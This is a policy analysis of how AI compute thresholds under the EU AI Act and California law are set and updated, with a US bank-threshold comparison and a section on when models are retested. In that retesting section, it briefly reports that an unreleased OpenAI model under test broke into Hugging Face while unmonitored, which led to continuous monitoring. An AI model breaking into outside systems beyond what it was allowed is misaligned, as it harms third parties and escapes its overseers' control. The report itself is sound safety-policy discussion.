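The last column counts only new models, while the other two are cumulative, so 165 and 15 are not directly comparable. The differences between the yearly medians suggest about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the number of new models in the frontier-relative tier stays between 14 and 16 a year. If models never leave that tier, it would still accumulate about 60 of them from 2025 to 2028.

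The flat number follows from the assumptions, and a short calculation shows how. In Kumar and Manning's data, a model size ten times larger attracts about ten times as much of the total compute. If this pattern holds exactly, the number of models within a factor *f* of the largest is:

number of models ≈ ln(*f*) ÷ largest run's share of the year's training compute

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and for a factor of ten, ln(10) is 2.3. If the largest run takes 16% of compute, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the result is 2.3 ÷ 0.16, or about 14 models. The formula does not include the growth rate of compute. The count depends on how concentrated the industry is, so it would rise to 46 if the largest run took 5% and fall to about 5 if it took half. A regulator could rely on a stable count only if the leading developers' share of compute stayed about the same.

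Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to the same years. Their result for 2024, which they left out of the fit, is a somewhat better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

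The forecast isn't a direct count of regulated models. It includes models that developers release only in China, for example, and it leaves out modified versions that could count as new models under the AI Act. The database also omits less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

Epoch AI separately projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first model it estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 and well within their interval.

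Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that meet a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch figure of about 30 for April 2025, so the count of 33 probably dates from soon afterwards and can't be used to check their median estimate of 77 for the end of 2026. When developers give no details, Epoch has to estimate compute from benchmark results. A regulator with the power to demand the figures would not need to estimate them.

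### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold therefore covered models at the frontier, while the American threshold of 10^26, then set by executive order, covered only models beyond it. Heim and Koessler described a threshold below the frontier as a very cautious approach that risked burdening developers of harmless models.

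By late 2026 the leading models were at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On that figure, 10^26 has become a threshold for models at the frontier and 10^25 is two orders of magnitude below the frontier, so the same numbers now amount to different policies than when they were set.

Anthropic nevertheless wants American law to use the lower number. Its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026), would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make sense. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives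 the same three figures.

Anthropic would thus take the EU's number and add a financial test, as American bills often do according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of a leading developer's new models. California's law might still cover the company, because one larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover its smaller models. McCandlish's statement also suggests leading developers can differ by a factor of ten or more in the compute they use, which makes compute a poor guide to who is ahead.

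David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes reported the argument that this threshold would cover developers of less capable systems, and that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. Safety rules could then protect established companies from competition.

Sacks's objection is a strong argument against a law based on compute alone. It is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which exempts any company below both the revenue and the spending test, however much compute it uses. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would have no duties under it. The companies with the most reason to complain are those just above either test, since they would have the same duties as rivals many times their size. The objection would also become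 strong again if legislators adopted the 10^25 threshold but dropped the company-size tests during negotiations.

### The updating rules as formulas

In the table below, C is the compute used for a model, T is the starting threshold and t is the number of years since lawmakers set it.

| Rule | A model is covered if |
|---|---|
| Fixed number with review | C > T, until the regulator chooses a new T |
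| Schedule | C > T × (planned yearly growth)^t |
| Frontier-relative threshold | C > largest run so far ÷ chosen factor |
| Constant capability | C > T ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t |
| Capability index | Model's score ≥ chosen score |
| Compute plus company size | C > T, and the developer's revenue or R&D spending exceeds a set amount |

**A fixed number** is easy to understand and lets developers plan around it, but it becomes outdated between reviews. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to five-fold a year. At 4.5-fold, it grows by a factor of 1.3 in two months, 4.5 in a year and 91 in three years. Heim and Koessler recommended checking at least every couple of months whether the American threshold needed an update. A three-year cycle like the Basel Committee's would be far too slow, even if every review ended in a decision.

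**A schedule** removes the delay but depends on a forecast. Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at the end of 2023 to a tenth of the largest run. According to Kumar and Manning, the largest model that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. If it was scheduled to rise 4.5-fold a year, it would have reached 4.6 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. If the largest runs are now at about 10^27, they have grown only 20-fold in three years, or 2.7-fold a year, and the threshold would be nearly half the largest run instead of a tenth. By the formula above, it would cover about 5 new models a year instead of 14. If both trends continued another two years, the threshold would exceed the largest run and cover no new models. The Federal Reserve's proposed index avoids this problem by using measured growth.

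**A frontier-relative threshold** changes as developers build larger models. Kumar and Manning sketch a version in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model at least a tenth as large. Fixing the threshold for three months lets developers know what it is when they begin a training run.

Like the Basel score, this rule doesn't account for cases where all the leading models become more dangerous together. One company's training run can also change another company's regulatory status. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's planned model of 3 × 10^26 would leave the tier without having changed. The regulator also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, which its developer may regard as a trade secret. And if compute stopped growing while algorithms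 kept improving, the threshold would stay the same as models became more capable.

**A constant-capability threshold** corrects for algorithmic progress. It uses *effective compute*, the compute a model would have needed to perform as well with the algorithms of a base year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, or 27 times as much.

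Regulators would have to agree on what "perform as well" means. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Loss changes smoothly as compute increases and is hard to manipulate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Effective compute based on loss would be roughly the same for both models.

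Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that regulators should not use effective compute, because research on efficiency gains was sparse, outsiders could not easily verify the figures, and publishing them might reveal a company's algorithms to its competitors. They thought the measure was better suited to companies' internal safety policies.

Their advice to count only pretraining in ordinary training compute now looks less sound. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, but they also reported that improvements made after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. The EU's broader count includes the computation used for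 fine-tuning, but may still understate what that computation achieves.

**A capability index** combines the results of many tests into one score instead of measuring compute. Gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning raise the score automatically. However, the score is only an estimate. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 153, the central estimate would put the model in the tier, but its developer could reasonably argue that it might belong outside.

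The choice of index also affects how quickly models reach the threshold. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of an acceleration in three, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A law tied to the fourth measure would not have reflected the acceleration. A score is available only after training, so an index could supplement a compute threshold but could not replace it as an early warning.

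In a related proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. For a legal tier, loss is also a problem because scores from different companies are hard to compare. Mowshowitz notes that they vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

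**Compute plus company size** uses a separate threshold for each of the opposing forces. The compute threshold can stay low, or fall as algorithms improve, while the revenue or spending test keeps small developers out. This solves much of the difficulty that Heim and Koessler identified, but it creates a gap. A company with $300 million in AI revenue and $800 million in research spending could train a dangerous model and have no duties under Anthropic's proposal. As algorithms improve, more companies of that size will be able to train such models.

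The financial test needs updating as well. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but AI companies can grow much faster than prices. A company whose AI revenue starts at $60 million and doubles every year would pass the threshold in the fourth year, even if inflation raised it by a few percent a year. The number of covered developers would therefore keep growing, though more slowly than under a threshold based on compute alone.

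### How far the rules diverge

Suppose that two regulators both start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One wants to keep covering models near the frontier, and the other wants to keep covering models with the same abilities. If frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their thresholds after three years are:

frontier-relative: 10^26 × 4.5^3 = 9.1 × 10^27 FLOP

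constant capability: 10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The first is almost 2,500 times the second. Both regulators have updated correctly, given what they set out to do.

The growth rate of 4.5 is probably too high for recent years. Kumar and Manning expect developers to devote a smaller share of compute to training, so their assumptions imply about 3.7-fold growth a year between 2025 and 2028. Redwood Research estimates 3.5. Comparing Gemini Ultra with today's reported frontier gives 2.7, but that result depends heavily on two uncertain endpoints.

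| Yearly growth of frontier compute | Basis | Frontier-relative threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | Middle of the historical range | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| 3.7-fold | Kumar and Manning's assumptions for 2025–2028 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| 3.5-fold | Redwood Research | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| 2.7-fold | From 5 × 10^25 in 2023 to about 10^27 in 2026 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

The efficiency rate is much less certain. A threefold yearly gain is commonly assumed, but recent data suggest that progress has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its own code, which was not in their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times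 as fast.

The curve alone can't show whether efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss falls both when a developer finds better algorithms and when it uses more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used a backlog of available compute. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a one-off catch-up, and projecting it forward for three years would be a mistake. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, though he doubts that the change is a measurement error.

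METR's study of Anthropic points to a smaller acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Capability gains, like loss, reflect more than algorithms, but they allow a rough test of how sensitive the threshold is. If efficiency gains alone had accelerated by the same amount, each year would bring two years' worth of the old progress, a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one.

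| Pace of efficiency gains | Yearly gain | Constant-capability threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 4.2-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Twice as fast | 9-fold | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The last figure is barely above the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose. A threshold that low would put nearly every general-purpose model in the upper tier, so compute would barely distinguish between them. The ninefold rate is only an illustration, but a regulator who wanted the threshold to track a constant level of capability would need a much better estimate of efficiency than any published so far, or would have to rely more on capability tests.

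With Redwood Research's growth rate and the original efficiency rate, the two thresholds still differ by a factor of about 1,200. Even if each year frontier compute grew only 2.7-fold and efficiency doubled, the factor would be about 160. More precise rates would narrow the gap somewhat but can't close it, because the frontier-relative rule identifies who is at the frontier, while the constant-capability rule identifies which models can do something that was considered dangerous when the threshold was set.

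A threshold set relative to the frontier and one adjusted for efficiency can classify the same model differently. A model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP uses less than a thirtieth of the compute of the largest runs, so a rule that covers only models within a factor of ten of the frontier would exclude it. But if efficiency has tripled each year, it has the effective compute of a 2023 model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 times as much as Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year. A regulator who thought Gemini Ultra needed close supervision in 2023 would need a reason to ignore this model now, such as reassuring test results or better defences.

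The AI Act gives the Commission grounds for moving the 10^25 threshold in either direction, because it mixes a test of capability relative to the frontier with a test of constant capability. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should move with the frontier, which currently means upwards. But Article 51(3) names algorithmic improvements as a reason for changing the threshold. Improvements that all developers share, including the leaders, don't change how much compute it takes to match the leaders. They matter mainly for a test of constant capability, which would push the threshold down.

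A law meant both to detect new abilities and to guard against known dangers needs two thresholds, each with its own updating rule. The most advanced models may have abilities that nobody has seen before, which is a good reason to require early notification and thorough testing for whichever models are at the frontier. Safeguards against a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, should apply to any model that poses it, even after the frontier has moved far ahead.

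## Who may change the threshold, and how fast

Even when regulators agree which trend a threshold should follow, someone needs the legal power to change it. Lawmakers can keep that power, so that every new number requires a new law. They can let an agency choose the number within limits. Or they can adopt a formula that changes the number without a further decision. California's legislature has kept the power, the EU has given it to the Commission, and US bank regulators are starting to use formulas.

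Being able to update a threshold quickly matters more for compute than for most regulated quantities. Redwood Research estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which means it almost doubles in six months. But companies and governments have more reason to press an agency to change a threshold if it can do so quickly.

### The EU's delegated act

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act. This is a binding rule that the Commission adopts with powers lent to it by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The EU treaties allow such delegation only for the non-essential parts of a law. Article 97 sets out the procedure, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, restates most of it:

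1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
3. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

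Either the Parliament or the Council can reject the new threshold, but neither can replace it with its own. The Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states in favour and their population. France and Germany together would fall well short of a qualified majority.

The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The period renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke the power at any time. Revocation would not undo a change already in force.

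These controls apply only once the Commission acts. Article 51(3) calls for changes "when necessary" but sets no review date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it also has no automatic formula. The Parliament and the Council can block a bad revision much more easily than they can force an overdue one.

### The stalled EU update

In July 2025 the Commission seemed close to revising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. The Commission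 preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

In October, a study for the Commission's research centre recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The researchers wanted the rules to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

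They also recommended a review every six months, with the option of an extra one if something important changed. Reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. To complement the reviews, they suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

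Article 97 gives the Parliament and the Council up to six months to consider a change. If either used the full period, a review held every six months would come due before the last change had taken effect. The recommended number could also go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

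In February 2026 an internal Commission document included a review of the compute threshold in its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 without clearer criteria, providers of models between the old and new thresholds would have little idea whether they were still likely to be covered.

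Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In July the EU's lawmakers adopted the Digital Omnibus, which makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act but does not amend Article 51, where the threshold is set. The threshold was therefore still the one from 2023 when enforcement began in August.

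In early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the date of the promised briefing, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has not taken the decision that would start the procedure in Article 97, and that procedure explains little of the delay, because even two full six-month objection periods would have taken less time.

While a threshold update is delayed, the upper tier keeps growing without anyone having decided that it should. Each month of delay therefore leaves a government that wants a smaller tier further from its goal.

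### How California's updating power became advice

Under SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027. According to a California Legislature summary, a board would also have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. A second test, a training cost above $100 million, would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the rules to models that cost less to train by lowering the compute threshold.

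Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that any framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which is an argument for some power to update the rules.

The next bill, SB 53, at first gave the power to the state's Attorney General. Under the July 2025 draft, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). If no regulation was ready in time, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force.

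The draft would also have prevented the Attorney General from adding developers with fewer resources, or those significantly behind the frontier, without a new law. The Attorney General could still have kept the tier focused on leading companies as the frontier moved. If the Attorney General found that the excluded developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft would have required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal. This is a sensible division of labour if the legislature acts on the reports, but a dangerous capability could spread to small developers faster than a bill could pass.

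Amendments had removed the power by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of amendments dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill. Three other business groups opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it.

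The committee's list doesn't show who asked for which change, but it does show that lobbyists can try to influence who has the power to change a threshold, as well as the number itself. A company that expects the rules to tighten may care more about who can tighten them in five years than about the initial threshold.

Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year and the legislature decides. The change also replaced an elected decision-maker, the Attorney General, with an advisory department whose director is appointed by the governor. Elected legislators must still vote on any new threshold, which makes them directly accountable for it.

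Proposed ballot measures have since revived the idea of an agency-set threshold. One of the size criteria in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* was training compute above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". A letter from the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, describes a measure under which a new state commission would also define a capability threshold.

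### What the Department of Technology has to weigh

The California Department of Technology must send its first report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether the definition of "frontier model" still covers models at the frontier, whether "frontier developer" still covers developers who are themselves at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" still covers those with ample resources. The department must take five factors into account. Three are the practical tests on which compute does well: early determination, simplicity and outside verification. The other two are the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules.

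If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of California's law allow. The July draft only required the Attorney General to take federal thresholds into account. If Congress adopted the 10^25 FLOP threshold proposed by Anthropic, the department would have a strong reason to recommend a threshold one-tenth of the present one. If Congress chose a much higher threshold, the department would have to decide whether matching it would still cover frontier models.

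The practical tests favour keeping compute as the measure, but doing so may not serve the purpose of the law. According to Sam McCandlish, the present definition misses most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, which most people would place at the frontier. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, which would cover more developers, or add a capability test. Capability tests, however, involve many choices about method and are hard for outsiders to repeat without access.

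The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026 and planned to publish them all with the commenters' names, which would let outsiders compare the final recommendation with what each company asked for. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, listed yearly due dates but no completed report.

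California's legislature would still have to pass a bill to adopt a recommendation made in January 2027. It normally finishes its session in September, and most new laws take effect on the following 1 January, so a new threshold would probably apply from January 2028. Legislators can make an urgent law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

California can move faster when its governor wants advice. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) is dated 18 September 2026. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that this was two years after the veto of SB 1047. A group of experts convened under the order helped the state produce recommendations within two months. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations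 include state safety standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

The main proposals concern what companies must do more than how the state should update its definitions. But if baseline standards covered every AI company, the compute threshold would matter less, because a developer that fell below it would still have to meet those standards. These proposals also need legislation.

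*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, but a copied definition does not change automatically when the original does. If California changed its threshold and the other two states did not, a developer could be in the stricter tier in one state and outside it in another.

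### The $50 billion bank threshold

US banking is an example of a legislature fixing a threshold and leaving it alone. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals), risk management and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis. Congress did not index the threshold. It let the Federal Reserve raise it for a few standards, such as plans for winding up a failed bank, but not for the core ones.

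Even some supporters of the act came to think the threshold was too low. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be more suitable. Banks near the threshold also asked for relief. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), urged a Senate committee to raise the threshold and argued that his bank's business model carried little risk. SVB had about $40 billion in assets at the time.

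Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets in May 2018, with votes from both parties. Banks with less than $100 billion left the stricter tier immediately. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion were due to leave 18 months later, but the Federal Reserve could keep any of the standards for them. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted rules that kept some of the standards and relaxed others.

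Congress had good reason to revise a threshold that had been frozen since 2010, but the increase to $250 billion gave the banks a much larger change than the freeze could justify. If Congress had indexed the original $50 billion, it would have reached about $58 billion by 2018 using consumer prices, or $69 billion using nominal GDP. At GDP growth of 4% a year, it would have taken 41 years to reach $250 billion.

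### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

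The old $50 billion threshold would have put SVB in the stricter tier well before then. So would an indexed threshold, which would have been no more than about $80 billion in 2021. Whether the stricter rules would have saved the bank is disputed.

In an April 2023 review led by Michael Barr, then its Vice Chair for Supervision, the Federal Reserve put much of the blame on SVB's managers, who had failed to control basic risks, and on supervisors who had noticed problems without forcing the bank to fix them. It also concluded that the 2018 law, the 2019 rules and a less assertive style of supervision had contributed to the bank's failure. It estimated that, under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Under the newer rules, SVB's first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

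Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 rules as Barr's predecessor, rejected the idea that they had caused SVB's failure. Michelle Bowman, then an ordinary member of the Board, objected that Barr had directed the review without the other members, and she called for an independent one. Critics also pointed out that supervisors already knew about many of SVB's problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

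The evidence that the stress-test rules contributed to SVB's failure is weak. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario in 2022 assumed very low short-term interest rates, so an earlier test would probably have missed the risk from rising rates that brought the bank down. The liquidity rules are more likely to have mattered. Had SVB been subject to them, it would have had to plan for them from the start, and might have bought fewer long-term bonds or grown more slowly. This could have mattered even though its 9% shortfall under those rules was small compared with the quarter of its deposits it lost in one day. Barr's review said that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would have made the bank more resilient.

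The threshold change therefore probably made SVB more fragile, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. The Federal Reserve also bears some responsibility, because the 2018 law allowed it to apply stricter standards once SVB passed $100 billion, and its own 2019 rules determined which ones the bank faced.

### Indexing bank thresholds

Regulators now want to avoid another long freeze. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule that raises a range of thresholds in its own regulations and then adjusts them in line with consumer prices, normally every two years. The Federal Reserve similarly plans to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Neither agency can index the $250 billion threshold, because Congress wrote it into law.

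Such intervals suit prices that rise by a few percent a year, but they are far too long for compute.

### Comparing the three arrangements

The table shows how much the largest training runs would grow during some actual or likely delays, if they grew 3.5-fold a year. The delays start at different stages, so they give only a rough idea of how quickly each route works.

| Route | Period counted | Length | Growth in largest runs |
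|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | From notification to the end of the objection period | 3–6 months | 1.4- to 1.9-fold |
| New EU law | Digital Omnibus, from proposal in November 2025 to entry into force | 8 months | 2.4-fold |
| California law | From the end of public comments to January 2028 | 19 months | 7-fold |
| US Congress | From Tarullo's suggestion in 2014 to the 2018 law | 4 years | 150-fold |

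Legislatures can act quickly when a deadline would hurt companies. The Digital Omnibus took only about two months longer than the longest objection period for a delegated act, because lawmakers wanted to postpone some of the AI Act's duties before they took effect in August 2026. An outdated threshold often creates no such deadline, especially if the most influential companies are comfortable with it.

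An agency can act on technical evidence without waiting for legislators to take up the issue, and a court can check whether it stayed within its powers. But an agency with discretion over timing can also do nothing, as the Commission has done so far. California requires a public recommendation every year but gives its department no power to act on it. The July draft of SB 53 came closer to combining a deadline with the power to change the threshold, although the old threshold would have stayed in place if the Attorney General missed the deadline.

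Under a formula, the threshold changes on schedule unless someone intervenes, so anyone who wants to keep the old number has to argue for it in public. Lobbying then focuses on the formula's design, as in the dispute over the Federal Reserve's factor of 1.2, where the choice of starting year is worth billions of dollars in capital. Accountability is also weaker once the formula is in use, because no official has to defend a particular result.

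For banks, the formula can use GDP or price figures that government statisticians produce independently. A frontier-relative compute threshold would depend on a figure from the developer of the largest model. If that developer overstated its compute, the threshold would rise for everyone, and some of its own smaller models might leave the tier. A formula for compute therefore needs an agency with the power to check the figures, even if the agency has no choice about the threshold.

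## When and how capability tests are repeated

Recounting a model's training compute helps only if the developer has trained the model further or miscounted the first time. Compute already used in training stays in the total, whereas a bank can lower its score by selling assets because each new score uses a new balance sheet. A retest therefore has to measure what the model can do and how people use it, since both can change while its parameters stay the same.

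Testers may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities (elicitation). A developer or customer may connect the model to new tools, such as a web browser, or to software that lets it plan, act, check the result and try again (scaffolding). A model that only specialists used may later reach millions of people. The risk can also change with circumstances, for example if hospitals fix the software flaws a model can exploit, or if criminals learn to use the model.

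Some of these changes make a model less dangerous, such as when its developer withdraws a tool or trains the model to lose an ability. But if the parameters are public, anyone can add the tool back, and further training may restore the ability, so a lower score is much more reassuring when the developer still controls access.

### What can trigger a retest

Retesting at fixed calendar intervals is easy to plan for and enforce. It also picks up gradual changes that nobody reports, such as better scaffolding written by outsiders. But a model can change the day after a test and not be tested again until the next scheduled date, while a model that hasn't changed still has to go through the full procedure.

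**A multiple of compute** ties testing to the pace of training. The developer runs a full test whenever its newest model has used, say, four times as much compute as the last one it tested. Leading companies have applied such rules to effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 10.5-fold. The time between tests would then be:

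| Multiple | Counting training compute only | Counting effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 4-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| 6-fold | 17 months | 9 months |

A compute multiple does nothing for a model whose training has ended, even if its users keep finding new things to do with it.

A material modification to a model, or new tools or scaffolding for it, can trigger a test of that model alone before users get the new version. Someone has to decide which changes are material, and the provider usually knows the most about them, though it may not know what tools its customers have added.

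A **screening test** is a cheap, automated test that a developer can run every week. A jump in the score triggers a full evaluation. The trigger level should be low, because a false alarm takes up a few days of testing, while a missed jump may leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

**An incident** prompts a retest when the other triggers have missed something. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now continuously monitors reinforcement learning on all its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the compute required.

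### What the EU Code and the companies require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (10 July 2025) combines most of these triggers. Signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or access to tools. They carry out a full risk assessment before release and repeat it if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools, a serious incident or the discovery of better test methods.

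A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The first exception is reasonable, but the signatory may have to test the model to know that it has not changed.

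Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models used only internally, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start when Anthropic itself makes this determination, a slow determination delays the analysis.

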